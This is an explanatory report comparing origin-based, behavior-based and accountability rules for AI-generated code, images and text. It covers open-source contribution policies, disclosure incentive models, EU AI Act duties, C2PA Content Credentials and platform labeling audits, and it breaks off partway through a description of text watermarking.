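# Provenance-based and behavior-based rules for controlling AI outputs

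## What separates rules about origin from rules about properties?

Software projects, online platforms and legislatures have made rules for AI-generated code, images, recordings and text. Some of these rules apply to work because AI made it. A project may refuse AI-written code, and a law may require a label on AI-made video. Other rules apply because of what the work is or does. Code that fails its tests stays out of the project, and a fake recording that defrauds someone is illegal, whether a person, a model or both made them. The choice between these approaches matters more as origin becomes harder to establish and as people do more of their work with AI.

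In this report, an artifact is the thing a rule applies to, such as a code change, image, recording or text. Its provenance is its origin and history, mainly whether AI made it. A provenance-based rule applies because AI made some or all of the artifact. A behavior-based rule applies because of the artifact's properties or effects, regardless of who or what made it. An accountability rule makes a named person responsible for the artifact, however it was made.

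Accountability rules need their own category because a reviewer often cannot see who wrote what. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about how they review code. They point out that authorship is no longer binary, since a person may prompt a model, rewrite part of the result and submit the whole. Reviewers infer the origin from clues such as the description and the tests, but they can at least ask whether somebody will take responsibility for the change. In the survey, 29.3% of respondents chose unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. These answers are self-reported, so they show what reviewers believe they do.

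### Trigger, test and consequence

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalization with a reason behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen exists because only responsible drivers should drive. Age is a rough proxy for responsibility, so some careful fifteen-year-olds must wait and some reckless adults get a license. Schauer's other example is a restaurant sign reading "No dogs allowed". Read literally, the sign keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, so the rule is over-inclusive, and it lets in bears and pigs, so it is also under-inclusive. In Schauer's sense, people follow a rule only if they stick to it even when it gives the wrong answer. A maintainer (one of the people who run a software project) who accepts a good AI-written patch despite a ban is treating the ban as a rule of thumb.

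A rule about AI can be divided into three parts: the fact that brings the rule into play (the trigger), the test that someone then applies, and the consequence. Under a flat ban on AI-written code, AI origin is the trigger, there is no further test, and the consequence is refusal. Under a behavior-based rule, the trigger is usually just that somebody submitted or published the artifact, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the test. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, examined the policies of 209 open-source projects and found several, including NumPy and SciPy, that accept disclosed AI-written code but prohibit AI-written bug reports. Software tests can separate correct code from incorrect code, but a report of a bug that does not exist looks like any other report until someone spends time trying to reproduce it.

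A rule's consequences can range from a label to blocking, removal or legal liability, but they are a poor guide to whether the rule concerns origin or properties. Code review is an example. Open-source projects commonly take in outside work through pull requests, which the project's maintainers review before accepting. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a parallel version of the code) into another. A merge block is a rule or setting that prevents the merge until some condition holds. According to *About protected branches*, a project on GitHub can block a merge until a set number of reviewers have approved it and a list of automatic checks have passed, though administrators are exempt by default. Outside services can report the result of a check, so a project could block a merge because a test fails or because a statement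 about AI use is missing. The block works the same way in both cases, but a failing test is a property of the code and a missing statement concerns its origin.

A similar distinction applies to notices on social media. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes work by Wittenberg and colleagues, who distinguish process-based labels, which describe how someone made a post, from harm-based labels, which indicate that it may mislead. Readers see a small notice in both cases. Here, "label" means a sign of AI origin that people can see or hear, and a notice about harm is a warning. A mark is a machine-readable sign of AI origin, such as signed metadata or a watermark (a pattern that a detector can find in the content itself). A disclosure is a statement by the maker or publisher that AI was involved. The law treats these differently. In its guidelines on the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act,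 the European Commission (2026) tells publishers of deepfakes that they cannot rely on a mark the AI company has embedded, because viewers cannot perceive it without technical tools.

Knowing only a rule's consequence can leave the rest of the rule unclear. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms file statements of reasons for their moderation decisions in a public database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examines the roughly 153 million statements filed under the heading "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions (showing the post to fewer people), and only 1.4 million for labels. Sekwenz warns that these figures do not establish that platforms mostly remove AI content for being AI-generated, since a post removed under this heading may have been removed because it was fraudulent or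 obscene. The figures also count statements rather than distinct posts, and platforms may label many posts without reporting it to the database.

### One patch and one speech

Suppose a coding agent writes a patch that stops a program from crashing when a user types a date in the wrong format, and someone submits it to three projects. The first project refuses AI-written code. The second merges any change that passes its tests and a code review. The third merges a change only if a named contributor can explain it and will maintain it.

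Suppose also that a video shows a politician withdrawing from an election in a speech that nobody gave. It too could be subject to any of three rules: that AI-made video must carry a label, that no video may deceive viewers about what a real person said, or that a named publisher must answer for every video. The table applies each rule to the patch, the video, and some similar cases.

| Artifact | Provenance-based rule | Behavior-based rule | Accountability rule |
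|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written patch that works; submitter can explain it | Project refuses it | Project merges it | Project merges it |
| AI-written patch that works; submitter cannot explain it | Project refuses it | Project merges it | Project refuses it |
| Hand-written patch with a hidden bug; submitter can explain it | Rule does not apply | Project refuses it, if a test or reviewer catches the bug | Project merges it, and the submitter owes the repair |
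| AI-made fake speech with a label | Video stays up | Video comes down if it still deceives | Publisher answers for it |
| The same fake speech, spliced by hand from real footage | Rule does not apply | Video comes down | Publisher answers for it |
| AI-dubbed translation of a speech the politician did give | Video needs a label | Video stays up | Publisher answers for it |

The ban on AI code does nothing about the hand-written bug, so a project that adopts it still has to review everything else. The behavior-based rule accepts a patch that works today even though nobody involved understands it. If the date format changes next year, a maintainer will have to work the code out from scratch. Accountability rules handle this case best and the video of the fake speech worst. A publisher who can be identified will hesitate to post it, but nobody can be held responsible for a throwaway account,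 and the video has done its damage by the time anyone investigates.

Several rules can apply to the same content. Labeling the fake speech satisfies the labeling rule, but under the European Commission's guidelines, the label should not influence the decision on whether the content is illegal. *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 study of social media policies, found a similar approach at two platforms, Vimeo and YouTube, which stress that they enforce their existing content rules against AI-made posts even when the uploader has made the required disclosure.

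### Conduct is a separate matter

"Behavior" here means what the artifact is and does, not how the contributor behaves. The two are easy to confuse because many responses to AI-written work target people. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) read 281 AI policies from open-source projects and organizations and counted 188 measures against low-quality AI submissions. The most common was closing the pull request (48.4%), followed by banning or blocking the user (20.8%).

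Limits on volume are the clearest example of a rule about conduct. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announced a setting that lets maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider has open at once. Someone who reaches the cap must close a request or get it merged before opening another. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, requests that an AI agent opens count toward the cap of the person using it. The same post says GitHub added the setting because developers now merge more than 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023, while a human reviewer takes about as long as before.

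AI clearly prompted the cap, but AI origin doesn't trigger it, and nobody has to test the code to apply it. The limit of three applies equally to ten careful hand-written fixes and ten careless generated ones. This makes the cap crude, but a maintainer can enforce it without guessing who wrote the code.

### Hybrids

A hybrid rule applies only if AI was involved in making an artifact, and its outcome then depends on a property of the artifact. Many deepfake laws work this way. Article 50 of the AI Act, reproduced in its current form in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires people who use AI professionally to disclose the deepfakes they make with it. The trigger is that AI generated or manipulated the content, and the test is whether the content resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appears authentic or truthful. The Commission's guidelines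 give an AI-generated video of a politician-like figure making a speech as an example of a deepfake. An AI-generated image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not one.

Without the requirement that AI made the content, the AI Act's duty would be a behavior-based rule. The Digital Services Act has such a rule, in nearly the same words, for very large platforms and search engines. It covers deceptive content made with any tool, including the speech spliced by hand from real footage, which the AI Act's duty does not cover. A hybrid rule like the AI Act's requires someone to establish that AI made the video and then judge whether it deceives, so it can fail at either step. Its advantage is that it leaves alone the large amount of AI-made content that could not fool anyone.

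A rule can also depend on who is accountable for the text. Article 50 requires disclosure for AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Software projects also mix these kinds of rules, which can be hard to tell apart. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) sorted 67 projects by their dominant approach: prohibition, AI-specific conditions such as disclosure and accountability, or the project's ordinary quality standards. They contrast llama.cpp, a program for running language models, which requires disclosure of all AI use, with the data-transfer tool curl, which applies the same licensing and quality obligations with or without AI. Two researchers classified every project independently, and they disagreed mostly over whether a project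 relied on AI-specific conditions or ordinary standards. Such disagreements are to be expected, because "You must understand the code you submit" reads as an accountability rule on its own but as closer to a hybrid under the heading "AI policy".

### What a rule about origin can be for

Schauer used the example of dogs in restaurants to argue that a rule is over- or under-inclusive only relative to the reason for it. People have at least five reasons for wanting a rule about AI origin, and the same rule can serve one of them well and another badly.

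One reason to make rules about origin is that origin can help predict quality. Of the 42 projects in Robles and German's collection that prohibit AI contributions, 33 gave code quality as a reason. Disclosure is a milder way to protect quality because, as Hora and colleagues note, it alerts reviewers that a change may need closer attention. Origin is a proxy for quality here, as age is for responsible driving, so the rule works only as well as origin predicts quality.

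Rules about origin can also settle legal status. Of the 42 prohibiting projects, 24 raised copyright and licensing worries, and 15 cited the certification of authorship. Some projects require contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and it is unclear how anyone can certify that for a model's output, even if the code passes every test.

A rule may also inform an audience. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) states that the AI Act's transparency duties are meant to help people recognise AI content and so reduce deception. These are two different aims, because a label can correctly tell people that AI made an image without helping them judge whether the image misleads.

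A record of AI use can help a project trace faults after the fact. Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data nearly word for word, and Hora and colleagues mention that such a record helps a project find and vet these passages later. It would also help if one model turned out to make a particular security mistake repeatedly.

The last of the five is to limit volume. The burden on maintainers was the most common reason for prohibition, cited by 34 of the 42 projects. A ban may well shorten the queue, but so may a cap on open pull requests, which doesn't require checking where a contribution came from.

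Some objections fit none of these purposes. Eight of the prohibiting projects refuse AI code on ethical grounds, such as models' energy consumption or the use of creators' work without consent, which apply regardless of the code's properties. Fourteen want contributors to learn by doing the work themselves.

A rule should be judged by whether it achieves its purpose, and the following sections use that standard. A ban that rejects good code may still succeed if it was meant to keep code of doubtful legal status out of the project. But if it was meant to improve the code, each good patch it rejects counts against it.

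## When does an output's origin predict its quality?

A maintainer who could check every patch instantly would not need to ask who wrote it to judge its quality. But checking takes time, so reviewers look for clues about which work deserves it, and AI origin is one possible clue. Its usefulness depends on how much AI-written and human-written work differ, how much of the work AI writes, and who admits to using AI.

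### What polish used to show

Before AI tools were common, a tidy patch with a clear description and its own tests was a decent sign that the author understood the project. Economists call this a signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers cannot see an applicant's ability, but they can see something the applicant obtained through effort, such as a degree. A degree signals ability as long as earning it takes able people less effort than it takes everyone else, because then only able people find it worthwhile. If a degree becomes easy for everybody to earn, employers learn nothing from it.

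Robles and German write that, in code review, the work of producing a plausible patch used to suggest that the patch was good. If it came from a newcomer, the work also suggested that the person might be worth mentoring, even if the patch was weak. They say AI undermines both inferences because it can write the patch, the description, the tests, the replies to reviewers and the revised patch. Yang and colleagues quote the Metasploit project, which makes security-testing software, on AI-assisted submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did".

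Reviewing code has not become easier as quickly as writing it. The maintainers of Kyverno, writing for CNCF, a foundation that hosts cloud software projects, recall the message that led to their AI policy: "20 PRs opened in 15 minutes". *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes reviewers' time as a finite shared resource, and contributors who submit unchecked work as leaving the checking to others. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, compared 294 projects' activity in 2025 with a forecast from earlier years and found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% below the forecast. The comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes that year.

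The best measurements of how language models changed what polish predicts come from job proposals rather than software. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models arrived, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion. In a simulated market where proposals carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

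Academic reviewers seem to have adjusted as well. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, examined 124,615 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. In the early years, wording one standard deviation more elaborate in an abstract was associated with a score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By the end, the figure was −0.015. Because the papers had also changed, Zheng compared the human reviews with machine reviews of the same papers, all written by one model family from one prompt in early 2025. In the machine reviews, the association barely changed (0.080 to 0.082), which suggests that the human reviewers had changed their standards.

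Knowing a text's origin might make polish a useful clue to quality again. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers they classified as human-written, and with a lower chance in those they classified as AI-assisted. But the classification came from an imperfect detector, and the data end in June 2024, so the findings concern much weaker models than today's.

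When a signal of quality becomes less reliable, people look for another. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after a platform introduced an AI writing tool, the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% and employers turned to work histories instead. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that journal editors will fall back on authors' pedigree. Such substitutes favor people who are already established, and they may not be very accurate. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. AI origin could also serve as a substitute signal.

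### A model with three cases

Suppose a project receives 1,000 submissions and a check always finds a defect if there is one. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions labeled as AI-written | 100 | 800 | 50 |
| Defective labeled submissions | 40 (40%) | 120 (15%) | 5 (10%) |
| Unlabeled submissions | 900 | 200 | 950 |
| Defective unlabeled submissions | 90 (10%) | 24 (12%) | 125 (13.2%) |
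| Checks per defect, labeled work only | 2.5 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Checks per defect, at random | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.7 |

In Case A, AI-written work is uncommon and much worse than human work. A reviewer who checks all of it finds 40 of the 130 defects with a third of the usual effort. The label is useful, although more than two-thirds of the defects are in work that people wrote.

In Case B, AI writes most of the submissions and writes them nearly as well as people do. Checking AI-labeled work instead of choosing at random saves the reviewer only about a quarter of a check per defect, so the label is almost useless. Either change alone would have removed most of its usefulness. If AI wrote 800 submissions but the defect rates stayed at 40% for AI and 10% for people, checking AI work would take 2.5 checks per defect, against 2.9 at random. If AI still wrote only 100 but the rates were 15% and 12%, the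 figures would be 6.7 and 8.1.

More generally, let *a* be the share of submissions with a label, *L* the defect rate among them and *U* the rate among the rest. Checking labeled work beats checking at random by a factor of

*L* / (*aL* + (1 − *a*)*U*)

This comes to 3.1 in Case A and 1.04 in Case B. Its maximum is 1/*a*, which occurs when every defect is in labeled work. So if 80% of submissions have a label, a reviewer can gain at most 25% by concentrating on them, however bad AI code is. A large gap in quality would still help the reviewer decide what to skip. If 40% of 800 AI submissions and 10% of 200 human ones have defects, skipping the human work saves a fifth of the checks and misses only 20 of the 340 defects.

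Case C is the same as Case A, except that half the AI users hide their use of AI. The 50 who disclose it are careful and 10% of their submissions are defective, while the 50 who hide it are careless and 70% of theirs are defective. The hidden AI submissions are mixed in with the 900 human ones, so a reviewer who concentrates on labeled work finds fewer defects than one who picks at random.

The label misleads only when the people who disclose AI use do better work than the average contributor, which here means a defect rate below 13%. If a random half of the AI users hid their use, labeled work would still be 40% defective, and the reviewer would find 20 defects instead of 40, at the same 2.5 checks per defect.

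### Who admits to using AI

A contributor who considers only their own interests will disclose AI use only if

cost of disclosing < chance of getting caught × penalty

The drawbacks of disclosing AI use include extra questions, delay and stigma. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) cites work by Reif, Larrick and Soll, who found that observers penalize workers for using AI. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) adds two influences that the inequality leaves out: disclosing can make a writer look honest, and people are more willing to disclose if others do.

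Deno, a program for running JavaScript, has a policy that comes close to the formula because it tries to keep the penalty for disclosing AI use small and the penalty for hiding it large. In the policy, as quoted by Hora and colleagues, there is no penalty for using AI, but maintainers threaten to reject any pull request they suspect of undisclosed use.

Suppose that disclosing AI use adds two hours of questions for a contributor. If undisclosed use has a 50% chance of being detected, a penalty equivalent to more than four hours of work is enough to make disclosure the better choice. At a 5% chance the penalty must exceed 40 hours, and at 1% it must exceed 200. An open-source project can refuse a patch or ban an account, but a ban means little to someone who can open another account. Disclosure therefore depends more on honesty as the chance of detection falls. Harsher penalties would also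 fall on people who wrote their own code but were wrongly suspected of using AI.

Careless contributors have the most to lose by disclosing, because extra scrutiny takes a careful person some time but may keep a careless person's work from being merged. This makes the pattern in Case C plausible. As reviewers rely more on the label to decide whose work to scrutinize, contributors have more to lose by disclosing, and reviewers can trust the label less.

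Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, build these incentives into a model of a content platform such as YouTube. A creator's AI-made work has value *v*. With a label, viewers value it at only *fv*, where *f* is between 0 and 1. If the platform catches the creator hiding AI use, the value falls further, to *fkv*, because viewers also lose trust. The platform catches hidden use with probability *β* and imposes a penalty *p*. Rearranging their payoffs, a creator prefers disclosing to hiding when

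*v*(1 − *f*) < *β* × [*p* + *v*(1 − *fk*)]

The left side is the value the creator loses by labeling the work, and the right side is the chance of detection times everything the creator loses if caught. Let *v* be 1 and *k* be 0.8, and suppose viewers halve the value of labeled work. If the platform catches 60% of hidden use, a penalty of about a quarter of the work's value is enough. If it catches 10%, which is lower than the model allows for, the penalty must be more than four times the work's value.

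In this model, the platform enforces its rule less as AI improves, because labels reduce engagement with work that viewers would otherwise have valued. It first sets a penalty high enough to prevent creators from hiding AI use, then lowers it enough to allow some hiding, and finally drops it. Maintainers earn no commission on hidden AI code, so they have less reason than the platform to stop enforcing a rule. The model also assumes that human creators can appeal a wrongful flag at no cost, so it understates the cost of enforcement.

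An older argument in economics suggests that sellers might disclose their quality without being required to. If they can prove it for free, the good ones do so, and buyers assume the worst about anyone who doesn't. The next-best sellers then have a reason to disclose too, and so on. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) summarizes this "unraveling" argument and notes that in practice the process often stops before everyone discloses. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure can be an equilibrium only if the benefit of disclosing practically always covers the cost.

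A more basic problem with AI origin is that contributors who did not use AI usually cannot prove it, even when reviewers would count that in their favor. In Case C, 900 of the 950 silent contributors have nothing to disclose, so reviewers would usually be wrong to assume that a silent contributor used AI.

Self-interest does not fully explain disclosure. *AI and the research assistant* reports that, in the raw data on economics working papers, single authors disclosed AI use more often than teams of any size. A simple model of reputational risk predicts the opposite, because a statement that "we used AI" on a paper with several authors does not identify who used it.

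### How real projects compare

There is some evidence for a gap like the one in Case A. Afroz and colleagues cite a report by CodeRabbit, which provides AI code review, that AI-generated pull requests contain 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones. If defect rates differ by the same ratio, a reviewer who checked only AI submissions would find 59% more defects per check than one who checked submissions at random when AI wrote 10% of them, but only 9% more when it wrote 80%.

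One software firm has gone past Case B. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked the firm as the share of pull requests labeled AI-authored rose from almost zero to about 90%. At that share, a reviewer who concentrated on labeled work could beat random checking by at most 11%. Any gap in quality also seems to have been modest. As the AI share rose, the proportion of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly, and follow-up fixes stayed flat. He, Agarwal and colleagues warn that developers may have used AI for safer changes, and that these measures miss slower damage to the code.

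"AI-written" may also be too broad a category. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared how often projects reverted commits (saved code changes) made by three coding tools and by people.

| Tool | Commits reverted, AI | Commits reverted, human |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

A reviewer looking for bad commits would have done better to check the human commits before those from two of the three tools. The human group probably includes some AI-written code, since many tools leave no trace. OpenHands may also look worse because people often use it in new projects, where they experiment more. Still, if tools differ this much, knowing which tool was used predicts quality better than knowing only that AI was involved, though a new version of the tool could change that.

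Disclosure is far from complete, as in Case C. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) counted disclosures in 19 scientific projects. At the median mainstream project, 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 carried a disclosure, even though all eight mainstream projects ask for one. At the median quantum-computing project, 0.43% did. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with a disclosure, so the label there mostly identifies that maintainer's work.

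Contributors may omit an AI label because a project prohibits it, rather than to hide their use of AI. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for AI tools. Among repositories with rules about commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting the AI and 3.5% require it. Case C depends on the untested assumption that people who hide AI use do worse work. Yang and colleagues note that little is known even about how often contributors comply with disclosure rules.

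### When a weak proxy is still worth using

Suppose a missed defect costs *m* times as much as a check. A submission is worth checking if its chance of being defective is greater than 1/*m*. In Case A, AI work is worth checking when *m* is above 2.5, and human work when *m* is above 10. Origin therefore affects the decision only when *m* is between 2.5 and 10, where only the AI work is worth checking. In Case B, origin matters only when *m* is between 6.7 and 8.3.

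Severe errors alone therefore don't justify screening by origin, because if a defect could expose users' passwords, human-written code needs a check too. Origin becomes useful when errors are severe and the project cannot check everything. In Case A, a reviewer with time for 100 checks finds 40 defects by starting with the AI work, compared with 13 by checking at random. In Case B, starting with the AI work finds 15 defects, compared with about 14 at random.

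A ban uses the same proxy without checking any submissions. In Case A, it rejects 60 good submissions to keep out 40 bad ones, which makes sense if the harm from a bad submission is more than 1.5 times the benefit of a good one. In Case B, it rejects 680 good submissions to keep out 120 bad ones, which makes sense only if that ratio is above 5.7. If the ratio is above 7.3, the project should refuse human work as well.

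Inspecting outputs directly works better than relying on their origin when the check takes little effort and is reasonably reliable. Suppose automated tests catch 60% of defects, regardless of who wrote the code. Running them on all 1,000 submissions in Case A would find 78 defects with little human effort, nearly twice as many as a reviewer would find by checking every labeled submission.

Regulators face a similar choice when they decide whether to prescribe what firms do or the results they achieve. A rule about results requires a way to measure them. *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of emissions limits that would require continuous monitoring of hundreds of thousands of smokestacks and pipes. It may be easier to require a filter and send an inspector to look for it. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese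 (2017) urges regulators to consider how they will enforce each kind of rule before assuming that a rule about results is better.

The comparison with emissions filters weakens the case for rules about AI origin in code. The filter rule works because an inspector can see a filter more easily than measure a year's emissions. A patch's behavior is often easier to check than its origin, since a maintainer can run the tests in minutes but may never find out who wrote it. Bug reports are a better case for a rule about origin because automated tests cannot screen them, but the maintainer still has to recognize AI writing or rely on the reporter to admit it.

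*Management-Based Regulation* describes a third approach, in which the regulator requires firms to make their own plans for meeting a public goal, rather than prescribing equipment or results. The closest equivalent in code review is a rule that contributors must test their own work and show the evidence. According to Yang and colleagues, the computer-vision library Kornia requires contributors to paste an excerpt of their local test logs with every functional change. A model can invent a log, but a maintainer can rerun the tests and compare the results, so an invented log is riskier to submit than a well-written description.

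## How can anyone tell that AI made something, and how often does this fail?

Applying a rule about AI origin requires evidence that AI made the artifact. The person who made it may declare that they used AI, or the AI tool may attach signed metadata to the file or embed a watermark in the content. Without either, an AI company can search its own records of what its model produced, and a detector can estimate from the content alone whether AI made it.

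| Evidence | If present | If absent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The maker admits to using AI | Very little, since many AI users stay silent |
| Signed record | A listed signer vouched for this file | Very little, since most files never had one and many lose it |
| Watermark | One company's model probably wrote or processed part of the content | That model may still have written it, and so may any other |
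| Match in a provider's log | That provider's model produced something very similar | Another provider's model may have made it |
| Detector flag | The content resembles AI work | The content may be AI work of an unfamiliar kind |

People rarely gain anything by falsely crediting their work to AI, so a declaration of AI use is usually believable. Some coding tools automatically add one to the commit message, though a contributor can delete it. But much AI-made content is never declared. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an August 2025 audit of TikTok accounts that post AI-made content with the help of AI agents. The creators had labeled 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12%. TikTok itself had labeled 1%.

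### How a signed record works

Content Credentials are signed histories attached to media files. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The current version of the standard, 2.4, dates from April 2026. The steps below come from version 2.3 and from C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide based on version 2.4.

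Suppose an image generator produces a picture of a flooded street. Its software then does the following:

1. It computes a hash of the file, which is a short string calculated from the file's bytes. Changing any of those bytes changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same one.
2. It writes a set of assertions, or statements about the file. One contains the hash. Another lists actions, in this case "created", with the time, the name of the software and a field called digitalSourceType.
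3. It collects references to these assertions, with a hash of each, into a claim, and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it.
4. If possible, it gets a time-stamp from an outside authority to prove when the signature existed. Without a time-stamp, the record stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires.
5. It packs everything into a manifest, normally inside the image file.

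To check the picture, a viewer's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest and verifies the signature.

The digitalSourceType field matters most for a rule about AI. Its value is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" if a model made the whole picture without using existing media as its main input. "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" covers existing material that a model has altered or enhanced, and "compositeSynthetic" covers a mixture with at least one AI-made element. There is also a value for human edits. The signer declares the value, and the standard includes no step for checking it against the picture.

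Each edit adds to the record. Suppose a camera signs a real photograph of a dry street, the photographer adds floodwater with an AI tool, and a picture editor then adjusts the colors by hand. The AI tool creates a second manifest, which starts with an "opened" action that points to the original photograph as an ingredient and then lists an edit with an AI source type. The tool should also keep the camera's manifest, and it includes a hash so that nobody can change the earlier history undetected. The picture editor's software adds a third manifest, with the source type for human edits. A viewer can then trace the picture back to the original photograph.

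Later signers may remove some earlier assertions, such as a location that would endanger somebody, but they must record the removal. They may not remove the list of actions or the hash. If a tool that doesn't support the standard edits the file, the file no longer matches the latest hash, and the chain fails at that point.

A signature alone proves only that somebody had a certain key, and anyone can make a key. The system therefore relies on certificates like those secure websites use (C2PA, 2025). A certificate authority checks the signer's identity and issues a certificate, and the C2PA Trust List names the authorities that viewing software should accept. C2PA froze an older, interim list on January 1, 2026. Katz (2026), who works for a company that sells provenance technology and is not an opponent of the standard, objects in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* that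 the firms building the signing tools also decide which signers to trust. Katz suggests giving libraries and archives a role.

### Valid records of false things

A valid manifest shows that a listed signer signed the file and that the protected parts have not changed since, but the content can still be false. In Katz's example, someone points a signing camera at a deepfake on a screen. The signature accurately records that the camera captured the image, so the deepfake now has a genuine camera record. To detect this, Sony stores depth information with the photograph, which can reveal that the subject was a flat screen.

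The standard and the software around it also cause problems. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analyzed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and concluded that they do not achieve their security goals. A photographer showed that a Nikon Z6 III would sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When the researchers later checked the image, one approved viewing tool reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, for privacy reasons.

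They also changed the GPS location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro without breaking its signature, because the phone had left the location out of the hash. Under the specification, a signer is not responsible for ordinary metadata such as GPS unless the signer copies it into a signed assertion. This rule is reasonable for engineers, but a viewer who sees a false location next to a valid signature is unlikely to know about it. Valid records can also stop passing the check over time. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed.

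Most of these flaws matter more for proving that a photograph is real than for labeling AI content, since a forger usually wants a fake to pass as a real photograph. But some people want a real photograph to look fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), uses the term "reversal" attacks for attempts to invert the signals so that real content looks synthetic or synthetic content looks real. In one version, somebody uses AI to make a near-copy of an authentic picture, gets the copy correctly identified as synthetic, and uses that result to cast doubt on the original.

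### What survives an upload

The record is fragile because the hash matches only the exact bytes of the file. When a platform compresses a picture, the bytes change and the hash no longer matches, even if the picture looks identical (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026). Many platforms discard the manifest altogether. A screenshot loses it too, because the phone creates a new file from only the pixels on the screen.

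Few images in circulation have a C2PA manifest. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by a standards body for the news industry, found manifests in 15 of the 6,845 images its crawler sampled in July 2026, or 0.22%. That was more than double the share in May. The count does not distinguish images that lost their manifests from images that never had any.

Uploading marked files is a better test of platforms. In October 2025 the technology publication Indicator uploaded 516 AI-made posts to five platforms, which labeled 169 of them. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105.

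Companies mark content in different ways, which was part of the problem. According to IPTC, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models. Instagram recognized some images from Meta AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta declares AI origin in an ordinary metadata field instead of a signed C2PA manifest.

The most recent audit, by Rijsbosch and colleagues, used outputs from ten AI tools and found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labeled 61% of uploads that carried standard AI marks. The platforms also commonly stripped the marks afterwards. A platform can therefore read a manifest, show its own users a label, and still give an unmarked file to anyone who downloads the post. If someone then uploads that file to another platform, the second platform has no manifest to read.

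Labels were rarer on deepfakes about important subjects such as elections and public health. Platforms had labeled only 33% of the ones that experts identified, and the median deepfake had 160,000 views. The experts counted any convincing fake, including those made with ordinary editing software, so even perfect AI marks would not have led to labels on all of them.

Young and colleagues recommend pairing the manifest with an invisible watermark that contains an identification number. If an upload strips the manifest, software can read the number from the picture and fetch a stored copy of the manifest. Somebody has to maintain that store, and platforms have to check it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, discussed below, also mentions that the manifest and watermark may contradict each other.

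### Watermarks in text

Copied and pasted text has no file to hold a manifest, so providers put the mark in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known early scheme in 2023. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, a function of a key and the preceding token divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favors green tokens. The division changes at every step, so readers notice nothing, but anyone who has the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

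Let *T* be the number of tokens, *γ* the share of the vocabulary on the green list and *g* the number of green tokens in the text. Somebody who writes without the key will choose green tokens at about the rate *γ*, purely by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

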